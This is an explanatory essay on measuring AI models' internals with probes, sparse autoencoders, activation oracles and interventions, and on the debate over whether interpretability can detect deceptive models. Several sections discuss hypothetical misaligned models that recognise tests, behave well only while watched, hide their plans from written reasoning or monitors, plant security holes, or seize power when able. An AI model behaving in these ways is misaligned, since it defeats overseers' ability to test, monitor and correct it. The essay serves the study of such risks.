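# Measuring the internals of AI models: its role in alignment research and what it can and cannot establish

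## What does it mean to measure a model's internals?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers don't write the steps of this calculation by hand, but design a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Alignment means that the model reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. A misaligned model pursues something else, and may do so while its outputs look fine. Measuring a model's internals means recording the numbers the network computes as it runs and converting them into a measure of some property, such as whether the answer it is producing is deceptive.

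### Weights, activations and outputs

A network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next unless someone trains the model further. The network computes activations afresh for each input, and they exist only while the model runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the weights as implementing algorithms that transform activations, step by step, into an output.

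Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer has a layout that is convenient to read. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its own results to a running total, the residual stream. In slightly simplified notation from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, the total after layer ℓ is

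h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention part carries information from one position in the text to another. The MLP part, a small network, transforms the information at each position separately. The activation that researchers read is usually this running total at one layer and one token. A small open model might have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, in which case it computes about 131 million such numbers while processing a text of 1,000 tokens.

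In a behavioural test, the tester gives the model inputs and judges its outputs without examining its internals. Exam-style benchmarks work this way, as does red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The written reasoning that many models produce before they answer is also an output. The computer scientist David Bau, in Yascha Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, called it "another output of the neural network", worth auditing but not a complete account.

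Suppose a model deletes a file, then answers "No" when a user asks whether it did. A behavioural tester compares that answer with the system's log. Someone who measures internals records the model's activations at the tokens of the answer and computes a deception score from them, which works even without a log. Recording activations requires access to the running network, which customers of a closed model normally don't have, though its developer does.

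### Probes

The simplest instrument is the probe, a small classifier. An activation goes in and a number between 0 and 1 comes out:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of numbers of the same length, fixed when researchers fit the probe. The product w·h is the sum of the two lists' entries multiplied pair by pair. Adding b shifts this total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, with large positive totals ending up near 1 and large negative ones near 0. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

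To fit a deception probe, researchers run the model on transcripts labelled honest or deceptive, save the activations, and search for the w and b that best separate the two groups. The model's own weights stay frozen. *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits its linear probes by minimising the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), averaged over the transcripts, where s is the total before the sigmoid and y is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. When s is far from zero, the loss is close to zero if s has the same sign as y and large if it has the opposite sign.

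The formula doesn't specify which layer or token h should come from, and papers choose differently. *Telling FIBS* fits separate probes at six layers, between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) takes h from the last token of the response, on the reasoning that the model has by then fully committed to an honest or a deceptive strategy. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a single layer and averages over all tokens of the response except the last five. So two probes that are both called deception probes may read different parts of the network.

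### A worked example

Suppose a network's activations have only two numbers, and fitting has produced a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The model gives an honest answer with activation (0.5, 1). The total is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 − 1 = −1, so the score is sigmoid(−1), or 0.27. The model then gives a deceptive answer with activation (2, 1). The total is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the score is 0.88. Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn these scores into decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the deceptive answer but not the honest one.

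Two answers are too few to show how good the probe is. Suppose the researchers test it on nine answers whose true labels they know. The four deceptive answers score 0.95, 0.88, 0.62 and 0.38. The five honest ones score 0.55, 0.27, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.05.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that an instrument flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags three of the four deceptive answers, so its sensitivity is 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. At the same threshold, the probe flags one of the five honest answers, so its false-positive rate is 20%. Both figures depend on the threshold. At 0.3, the probe flags all four deceptive answers and still flags only one honest answer. At 0.6, it flags no honest answers and sensitivity stays at 75%, but at 0.9 sensitivity drops to 25%.

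Researchers often want one figure that does not depend on the choice of threshold, and they usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves across the scale. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Four deceptive and five honest answers make 20 pairs. The deceptive answer scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.38 and the honest answer scores 0.55, so the AUROC is 19/20, or 0.95. A probe that scored answers at random would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1.

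A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless for a given job. If 10 answers in 10,000 are deceptive, the invented probe, at its threshold of 0.5, will catch seven or eight of them and also flag about 2,000 honest answers. Published AUROCs are often higher than 0.95. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports an AUROC of 0.999 at the best layer of a model with one billion weights, 0.44 higher than that of a classifier that used only word frequencies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, probes reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets when the researchers trained and tested them on separate parts of the same dataset. This is an easier test than real use, where a probe has to classify answers unlike those in its training set.

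### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require a researcher to know in advance what to look for. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, which researchers call features, from a large dictionary. For each activation, the SAE outputs a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a reconstruction of the activation built from the features with nonzero strengths.

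Training balances two terms. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues give, the SAE minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the reconstruction and z is the list of strengths. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of all the strengths, so it penalises descriptions that lean on many features at once, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is.

Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations holds three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 of the first plus 1.6 of the second, or 2 of the third. Both descriptions are exact, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.28 for the first description and 0.20 for the second, so training pushes towards the single feature. Its strength will settle at 1.95 rather than 2, because the small error adds less to the loss than the lower penalty removes. This is the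 shrinkage effect. One remedy, the top-k SAE, replaces the penalty with a rule that only the k strongest features may be active.

For large language models, such dictionaries can contain millions of features, all initially unlabeled. A person or, more often now, another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and guesses what they have in common. That guess becomes the feature's label. When reading a chart of features, it is easy to forget that the labels, unlike the directions, did not come from the network.

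### Tools that answer in words

Activation-to-text tools turn activations into sentences without using the dictionary. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions in ordinary English about a target model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains the layer, a few placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers rescale one of the target model's activations to match the size of the vector in the oracle's residual stream, then add it to that vector. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, which they train further on about a million examples with known answers: questions about the instructions the target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to supply the words just before or after the activations.

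One test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word from the activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that worked on internals. That is far from reliable, though a random guess at an English word would almost never be right.

An oracle works much like a probe when the question allows only two answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. The researchers asked an oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and compared how strongly it favoured "evaluation" and "deployment" as its reply. They asked with the options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

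A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in text without needing a question or known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports how researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained two copies of a target model as a pair. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The autoencoders recovered between 60% and 80% of the variance in the activations, where 0% corresponds to guessing the average activation every time and 100% to a perfect copy. The training objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The text is readable because the researchers first trained both copies on written summaries and applied a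 penalty during later training.

This kind of output reads like testimony, so it should be treated with care. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows an explanation that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that contained nothing like it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) repeats a warning from the oracles' developers that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a less obvious problem, which is that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. When this happens, a researcher with the transcript could have got the same answer by reading it.

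### Interventions

Probes, SAEs and activation-to-text tools read a network's activations without changing them. An intervention changes the activations partway through a run and lets the run continue, so that researchers can see how the change affects the output. A network can carry information that it never uses, so finding information in its activations does not by itself show that the information affects the output.

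Steering changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations for two opposite kinds of case. Barez and colleagues describe a refusal direction computed this way from requests that a model refuses and similar ones that it grants. Shifting activations along this direction can strongly change how readily the model refuses.

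Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity. Researchers may set a whole component to zero, or remove only the part of an activation h that lies along a chosen direction w, which means replacing h with h − (h·w / w·w)w. For the deceptive answer in the worked example, h = (2, 1) and w = (2, −1), so h·w = 3 and w·w = 5. The new activation is (2, 1) − 0.6 × (2, −1) = (0.8, 1.6). Its probe score is 0.27, the same as the honest answer's. Researchers would have to let the model finish the run to find out whether it now says something true. Even if its answer improved, that would fall short of a lasting repair.

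Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. A researcher might ask a model for the capital of France, then ask for the capital of Italy and insert an activation from the first run at the same place in the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that place carried information about the country and later layers used it. Researchers usually measure the effect by comparing the model's preference for the original answer with and without the patch.

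Fraser-Taliente and colleagues both read a model's activations and intervened on them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", which the model tended to complete with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had begun the second line, the autoencoder's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited that text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two activations. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled, so the text had captured some, but probably not all, of what drove the rhyme.

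### Complete access, no labels

An artificial neural network is much easier to measure than a living brain. Bau told Mounk that it can take neuroscientists five years to look at a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals within a few minutes. Researchers can read every number in the network without using electrodes or damaging it. They can also copy the model, run it again on the same input, change one word or one activation and compare the two runs, then discard the copy and start over. Sharkey and colleagues say this level of access and control is not possible in biological systems.

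The numbers have no labels, however, and individual neurons are hard to label because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. In the residual stream, even the choice of axes is arbitrary, because one could rotate the coordinate system, adjust the weights to match and get the same outputs from different lists of numbers. The 2 in the activation (2, 1) of the worked example therefore means nothing by itself. It counted towards deception because somebody had sorted a set of answers into honest and deceptive ones and fitted w to the difference.

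When a measurement sorts texts by a property such as language, anyone can check the result by reading them, but no text can be consulted to check what a model internally takes to be true. Anthropic says it scores its autoencoders on reconstruction because nobody knows what a given activation encodes, and so nobody can directly check whether an explanation of it is accurate.

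## Does alignment research need to look inside models?

Nobody can look up whether a reading of a model's internals is correct, so a developer might reasonably prefer to judge models by what they do. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how networks produce their outputs. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) describes it as one of the main strategies researchers have proposed for alignment, because people who understand how a model reaches its decisions can better assess whether it is behaving safely. Many people in AI safety have held the stronger view that studying behaviour alone can't be enough.

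### The argument from behaviour

The argument for the stronger claim runs as follows.

1. Two models with different aims can give the same outputs on every input that testers try.
2. A capable model may recognise a test, and a misaligned one may then behave well until the test is over.
3. So a clean test record can't separate an aligned model from a misaligned one that recognises tests.
4. Only the models' internals remain, so researchers have to look there.

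The claim about matching outputs is close to a matter of logic, since two models can agree on every tested input and differ on an untested one. For example, one coding assistant might write sound code for everybody, while another inserts a security hole only when it works on a certain company's files. Testers who never use those files will see no difference. They also can't try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

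Engineers often face this problem. They drive a few loaded lorries over a new bridge and then trust it with other lorries, because a bridge doesn't respond to being tested. A language model might behave differently when it is tested. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to accept the whole argument, writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that models can already tell when someone is evaluating them. If a model's behaviour depends on whether it is in a test, the tested cases are not a fair sample of the rest.

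Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model would pass every test, and a misaligned one would slip up on 5% of tests, independently of one another. After 100 clean tests, the chance that the model is misaligned is

0.1 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ / (0.1 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.07%

If the misaligned model recognises every test and never slips up, its chance of passing each test rises from 0.95 to 1, and the chance that the model is misaligned stays at 10% however many tests the developer runs. But if it recognises 99 tests in 100, it slips up on 0.05% of tests. A hundred clean tests then lower the chance of misalignment only to 9.6%, and 10,000 lower it to about 0.07%. The argument therefore holds only if the model recognises practically every test. If it fails to recognise a few, behavioural testing still works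 but takes many more tests, provided that the unrecognised tests would tempt the model to misbehave.

Moving from behaviour to internals also requires assuming that the internals of the two models differ in a way that somebody can read. The intuition, as Nanda gives it, is that a sophisticated deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder. That may be true, but the premises about behaviour don't establish it.

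### Discovering, correcting and ruling out a fault

People who say that alignment research needs to look inside models may mean that this is necessary to find a fault, to fix one, or to confirm that a model has none. People debating the question tend to conflate these claims, although they require quite different evidence.

Discovering faults is the least demanding task. A single bad output shows that something is wrong, and red-teamers find faults this way without recording any activations. Testers cannot try every input, but this only means that some faults will take longer to find. Models that recognise tests are a bigger problem, because testers will miss the faults that such models conceal, which are the ones they most need to find. Testers can still respond in other ways, such as by making tests look more like ordinary use. These limits of testing are a good reason to want internal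 measurements for discovery, but they make those measurements necessary only for a model whose faults behavioural methods never reveal.

None of the premises concerns correcting unwanted behaviour. Developers routinely train such behaviour out of a model without knowing which weights produced it. But they can't tell from the outputs whether the cause is gone or the model has merely become better at concealing it.

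The argument for looking inside models is strongest when a developer wants to confirm that a model has no concealed fault. The developer then needs to know how the model would behave on inputs that nobody tried. If the model can recognise tests, its behaviour in them is no longer a good reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere, so behavioural evidence alone can't confirm that the fault is absent. This doesn't show that evidence from the model's internals can.

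### The case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that many of the risks associated with AI stem from the opacity of models. He says developers can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out, because nobody designed the mechanisms that would produce it. Developers do look for deception by interacting with models, which he compares to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He thinks the results are unreliable because a deceptive model could also deceive its testers.

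Amodei also wanted evidence that would settle the argument over deception and power-seeking in models. At the time, he wrote, nobody had solid evidence of either in truly real-world conditions, because nobody could catch a model in the act of thinking such thoughts. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found thoroughly compelling and others laughable. He also expected benefits largely unrelated to deception. Developers discover jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, only by trying them, but seeing the internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically. Lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain.

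Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. On these dates, the systems would arrive at least three years before reliable diagnosis, which makes the work urgent. He asked companies and academics to work on interpretability faster, and he argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to let interpretability catch up. Two years would not close even the shortest gap, although Anthropic had also set itself a much earlier goal of detecting most model problems by 2027.

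So the essay makes a better case for investing in interpretability, or for slowing down, than for relying on interpretability. Amodei did say that the race isn't all-or-nothing and that each advance helps. But Anthropic had found only a little over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean about 3% had been found. Investigators may well find the fault they are looking for in that 3%, but they can't use it to show that the other 97% is harmless. Amodei also has a stake in the argument, because he runs a company that, by his own account, is trying to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

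Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, had set a higher standard years earlier, while he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of conversations with him, describes an audit in which developers would use every available tool to check what a model had learned before deploying it. If they found something dangerous, they would discard the model and try again. Olah wanted the tools to catch problems reliably, without having to "get lucky".

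Olah's team measured progress towards this with an auditing game. One researcher secretly modifies an image classifier, for instance by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then has to use only interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. If investigators won such games nearly every time, an audit that found nothing would be good evidence that a model had no fault of the kinds they had practised on. Teams at Anthropic have since played a version with language models, and several found the planted fault.

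On this account, however, the audit should help as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. That covers a model that has innocently learned the wrong goal, such as a stand-in for what its developers wanted, but not the deceptive model for which internals are indispensable according to the argument from behaviour.

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger says that he can imagine feeling good about humanity's chances only if powerful tools give developers insight into models during training. He argues that if developers can't see how a change in training alters a model's internal structure, they have to get that structure right on the first try, and he is very sceptical of people's ability to do that with almost anything. He calls transparency "the least replaceable necessary condition", but lists others, such as persuading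 the leading developers to use the tools and having a clear training goal for the tools to enforce.

Hubinger's loop fills a gap in the argument from behaviour, which doesn't cover how developers would fix a fault. But it still depends on that argument, because developers need the loop only where outputs mislead them about what training has done. If outputs gave them good feedback, they could make a change, watch the behaviour and try again, as they do with most other properties of a model.

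### Whether other methods do the job better

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, another AI safety researcher, rejects most of the twenty proposed benefits of interpretability that Nanda compiled. His general complaint is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they would probably do better without it. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he would expect ordinary prompting to have played a large part in the discovery.

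One of Segerie's examples is induction heads, the parts of a transformer that help it continue a repeated sequence. Supporters of interpretability cite them as evidence that it can help predict what future models will do, because the heads appear at the same time as a sudden gain in ability during training. Segerie replies that researchers noticed the gain by tracking the model's errors and by asking it to copy random sequences. By looking inside, they learned only that the gain coincided with the appearance of the heads.

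He also objects to the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking each for danger. A feature that responds to guns may show only that the model can recognise a gun. He compares the approach to judging whether a molecule is dangerous by checking its individual atoms. The properties that matter, he argues, such as the ability to hack or an awareness of its own situation, belong to the model as a whole, and some depend on its surroundings. This objection applies to finding dangers as well as ruling them out. Even a complete list of harmless-looking features would not show what the model does when it combines them.

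Segerie would rather prevent the problem by having developers keep models' reasoning in plain English and read it. He thinks the first dangerous models will have to write out long plans to carry them out. He put the chance that models will work this way at about 60%, although the author of the hypothesis had put it at 20%. He adds that perfect interpretability would still leave people in danger, just as atomic bombs are dangerous even though physicists understand exactly how they work.

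Segerie had quoted Hubinger in his post on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability tools. Hubinger replied in a comment that he considers the other methods even harder. He doubted that a model would need to write out its deception in a form that people could read. This seems to me the weak point in Segerie's alternative, since written reasoning is an output, and a model that can keep its plans out of its answers may be able to keep them out of its written reasoning too.

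Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that nobody should judge new science by listing its uses in advance, and asked readers to imagine Galileo justifying astronomy that way. Segerie replied that the same argument would recommend any research programme. Ngo's argument does support funding interpretability as basic science, but not the claim that alignment needs it, because showing that it does would require identifying what would go undone without it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants that Segerie has three valid general reasons for doubt, but says a blanket critique has to show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of possible futures. That is much harder than showing that prompting finds more faults today.

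In a later review of his own post, Segerie wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect. He considered progress in interpretability more feasible than before, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that read and steer directions in the activations. He still stood by what the post said about priorities.

### Whether networks are too complex to explain

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network from its neurons and the connections between them. They argue that networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part explains. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason for AI researchers to attempt the equivalent.

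They also point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fits into about a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. They suggest that if such a short description captured what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary keeps the general pattern but drops the rare cases, which are often where the risks are.

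Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, and they call its returns "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind spent months tracing how its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, and the parts it identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

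Advocates have conceded some of this. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, acknowledges growing concern that much of the field's work has had no practical impact, and proposes judging it by the concrete decisions it makes possible outside interpretability research. On the argument about compression, Olah had already accepted that a faithful explanation might be as long as the Linux kernel's source code, but he thought people could understand it with enough work. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts discusses the view that AI is an engineering discipline in which results matter more than understanding. He calls this a "wait and see" position that may be reasonable, but says people who hold it should hope somebody else is trying the alternative.

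Hendrycks and Hiscott still support work on internals. They favour representation engineering, which reads and steers patterns of activity across many neurons, and they say it has made models more honest and harder to attack. A probe can likewise measure something about a network without explaining much about how it works, just as a barometer measures pressure without explaining much about the weather. Their objection therefore considerably weakens the hope of understanding a whole model, but barely weakens the case for measuring one property of it. The objection matters most when an investigator wants to confirm that something is absent from a model, because the rare cases that a summary leaves out are the ones the investigator needs to check.

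Easy access to the network doesn't remove the difficulty either. A reader with a background in neuroscience, commenting on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, wrote that many interpretability researchers seem to assume neuroscience would be solved if recording from brains and intervening on them were as easy as it is with neural networks. The reader considered these advantages important but not enough to overcome the fundamental problems that hold neuroscience back.

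### One imperfect defence among several

Nanda wrote his essay against the belief, which he had once held, that interpretability offers a realistic route, and perhaps the only one, to highly reliable safeguards. He first presented the essay as a response to Amodei, then noted in a correction that, on a closer reading, Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability was the only reliable path.

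Nanda objects that people apply a strict standard to behavioural tests and a lenient one to internal instruments. A deceptive model can pass a behavioural test, but an internal instrument can also miss deception, even when the model isn't trying to hide it, because features overlap and the best tools reconstruct activations with errors. Nanda asks how much of a model someone would have to understand before concluding that it contains no mechanism for deception, and whether 90% would be enough, or 99.99%.

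One commenter suggested building a system from only the 99.9% that researchers understand. Another replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it addressed. Nanda worried that a reconstruction can carry information nobody has noticed, so the system would contain more than its builders realized.

Nanda concludes that neither internal nor behavioural methods, on their present course, will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". He is less sure what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might achieve. For the powerful but less extreme systems that come earlier, he recommends combining imperfect defences. Behavioural defences include reading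 a model's written reasoning, editing that reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that it isn't in a test, questioning many copies separately to look for inconsistencies, and setting traps that tempt the model to reveal its intentions. Nanda would probably start with the written reasoning, and he values interpretability largely because it may fail on different occasions from the other defences.

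How much a probe of a model's internals adds to a monitor that reads the model's reasoning depends on whether they miss the same attempts at sabotage. Suppose the monitor misses 30% of attempts and the probe misses 40%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 12%. If the probe misses everything that the monitor misses, they still miss 30%.

Commenters gave Nanda reasons both for and against relying on internals. One pointed out that companies put far more effort into making commercial models sound friendly than researchers put into the outputs of laboratory models, so internals may be more faithful than outputs in the models that matter most. Nanda agreed in principle, and said he had tried to choose behavioural methods that could work despite this pressure. A researcher in AI control, which aims to use models safely even if they are misaligned, thought he relied too much on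 written reasoning, because future models may reason in vectors that nobody can read as text. The same researcher doubted that anyone could convince other people that a model is deceptive without behavioural evidence. If that is right, it will take something a model did to persuade people, and Amodei's hope of settling the public argument by looking inside models will be disappointed.

Nanda has held to this position since. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised his view as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In that interview, Nanda said he no longer thinks interpretability can guarantee that a system isn't being deceptive, and that he doesn't think anything else can either. He didn't want people to give up on the field, and he described himself as a convert to probes. By December 2025, his team had turned from complete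 reverse-engineering to work it could test on current models, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

### What internals leave undecided

Leaving aside random sampling, a model's weights and input together determine its output, so two models that would behave differently on some untried input must have different weights. A complete copy of the weights therefore contains enough information to determine what the model would do in any situation that somebody can specify, but that information is hard to extract. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment may be to run it in that exact environment. If so, studying the weights would be no more efficient than testing behaviour, and researchers would still have to run the tests.

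Activations can establish less about a model than its weights can, because they show only what the network computed on the inputs it received. Segerie quotes Hubinger's argument that a model that would seize power if it had the chance needn't be planning to do so beforehand, just as a factory cleaning robot needn't have a plan for finding itself in a jungle. The model may behave well because that is a good general strategy while somebody is watching. Its activations might then contain no deceptive plan for a probe to find on any test, although its weights would still lead it to seize power when the opportunity came.

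Whether a model does good or harm also depends on its surroundings. For example, if a model follows whatever instructions it finds in a book, measuring the model alone cannot show which it will do, because that depends on the book's instructions.

So internal measurements are the same general kind of evidence as test results, and their value depends on how much they differ between aligned and misaligned models. Take the developer who still puts the chance of misalignment at 10% because the model may recognise every test. Suppose an instrument flags 75% of misaligned models and 20% of aligned ones. If it doesn't flag this model, the chance falls to about 3.4%, a larger drop than any number of those tests could produce. But if the instrument flags only 20% of the misaligned models that are good at recognising tests, the chance stays at 10% when the model isn't flagged.

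## What kind of claim does a measurement of internals support?

An instrument can usefully change a developer's estimate of how likely a model is to be misaligned, even if nobody knows why the instrument works. Papers about model internals usually claim more, for example that a layer represents deception, that a direction controls refusal, or that certain components are the mechanism behind a behaviour. These are causal claims, and a correlation doesn't establish them.

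*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal reasoning. Its levels are association (whether two things occur together), intervention (what happens when somebody changes one of them) and counterfactual (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Evidence from a lower level can't by itself establish a claim at a higher one.

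### Refusal at three levels

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their running example. Suppose researchers record whether a model refuses each of a set of prompts and save the activation h at one layer. The question at the level of association is whether h helps to predict refusal, or in symbols whether

p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal)

If a model refuses 30% of all prompts but 90% of those that score high on a probe, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from the layer the probe reads. They can't yet say that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect violent words and pass that information to that layer and, by a separate route, to whatever produces the refusal. The probe would then predict refusal well from a layer that plays no part in refusing.

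At the level of intervention, researchers replace the activation with a value h̃ of their own choosing and compare

p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) with p(refusal)

The "do" means that the researchers set the activation rather than just observing it. If refusals then rise from 30% to 85%, they have shown that setting the activation changes the refusal rate under the conditions they tested. Joshi and colleagues say this doesn't make the activation *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network might have the same effect. The result also doesn't show that the intervention would work against a new kind of jailbreak.

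An average can also hide what happens to individual prompts. Out of 100 prompts, the model refused 30 before the intervention and 85 after it. It may still refuse the original 30 and now refuse 55 more, or it may refuse 65 new ones and now comply with 10 that it used to refuse. The average is the same in both cases, but a developer would want to know about those 10.

A counterfactual question concerns one case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt that worked. A correct answer supports a claim about that run only. To answer such a question with Pearl's method, researchers infer the background conditions behind what they observed, change the variable of interest, and work out the new result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, changing the variable, and that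 most counterfactual claims about networks are therefore intervention claims stated too strongly.

This seems too strict for the simplest cases. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same morning, but researchers can run the same prompt twice, with the same random numbers for sampling, and change one activation in the second run. The background conditions are then identical. The difficulty returns when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it hadn't believed that the user was a doctor. Many different activations could count as not believing it, and other beliefs would probably have changed too. Copying a single vector from another run doesn't settle which of these alternatives the question is about.

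### How "can be decoded" becomes "the model uses it"

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. A probing study estimates how well a classifier can predict refusal from the model's internal activations, h. A steering study estimates how much the refusal rate changes when researchers alter h. Readers can't tell from the word "represents" in an abstract which of these quantities the researchers measured.

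An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every value but one. Suppose that in an invented network P, the model refuses because later layers read an internal representation h. In a second invented network, Q, an early layer detects harmful requests, triggers the refusal directly, and also writes the result to h, which nothing reads. A probe on h might reach 95% accuracy in both networks. The probe's accuracy is therefore identifiable from probing, but the effect of changing h is not, because it is large in P and zero in Q. More labelled prompts would make the accuracy estimate more precise without distinguishing the networks, whereas changing h on a single suitable prompt could tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them, weighing them or picking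 them up.

Research on parts of speech in the language model BERT shows why decoding information from a model doesn't establish that the model uses it. A linear probe on BERT's activations identifies whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on more than 97% of the time, which people often take to mean that BERT represents parts of speech. But other researchers found that similar probes could also reach high accuracy on randomly assigned labels, which suggests that much of a probe's accuracy can come from memorising the labels. When another team removed the information that part-of-speech probes rely on, BERT predicted missing words almost as well as before.

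Labels can also mislead when two properties coincide in a dataset. If the honest answers are all formal and the deceptive ones all informal, a direction that separates honest from deceptive answers separates formal from informal ones equally well. The label "honesty" then describes the researchers' choice of examples as much as it describes the direction. Researchers can distinguish the two properties by collecting informal honest answers and formal deceptive ones, although it is often hard to know whether an answer should be labeled deceptive.

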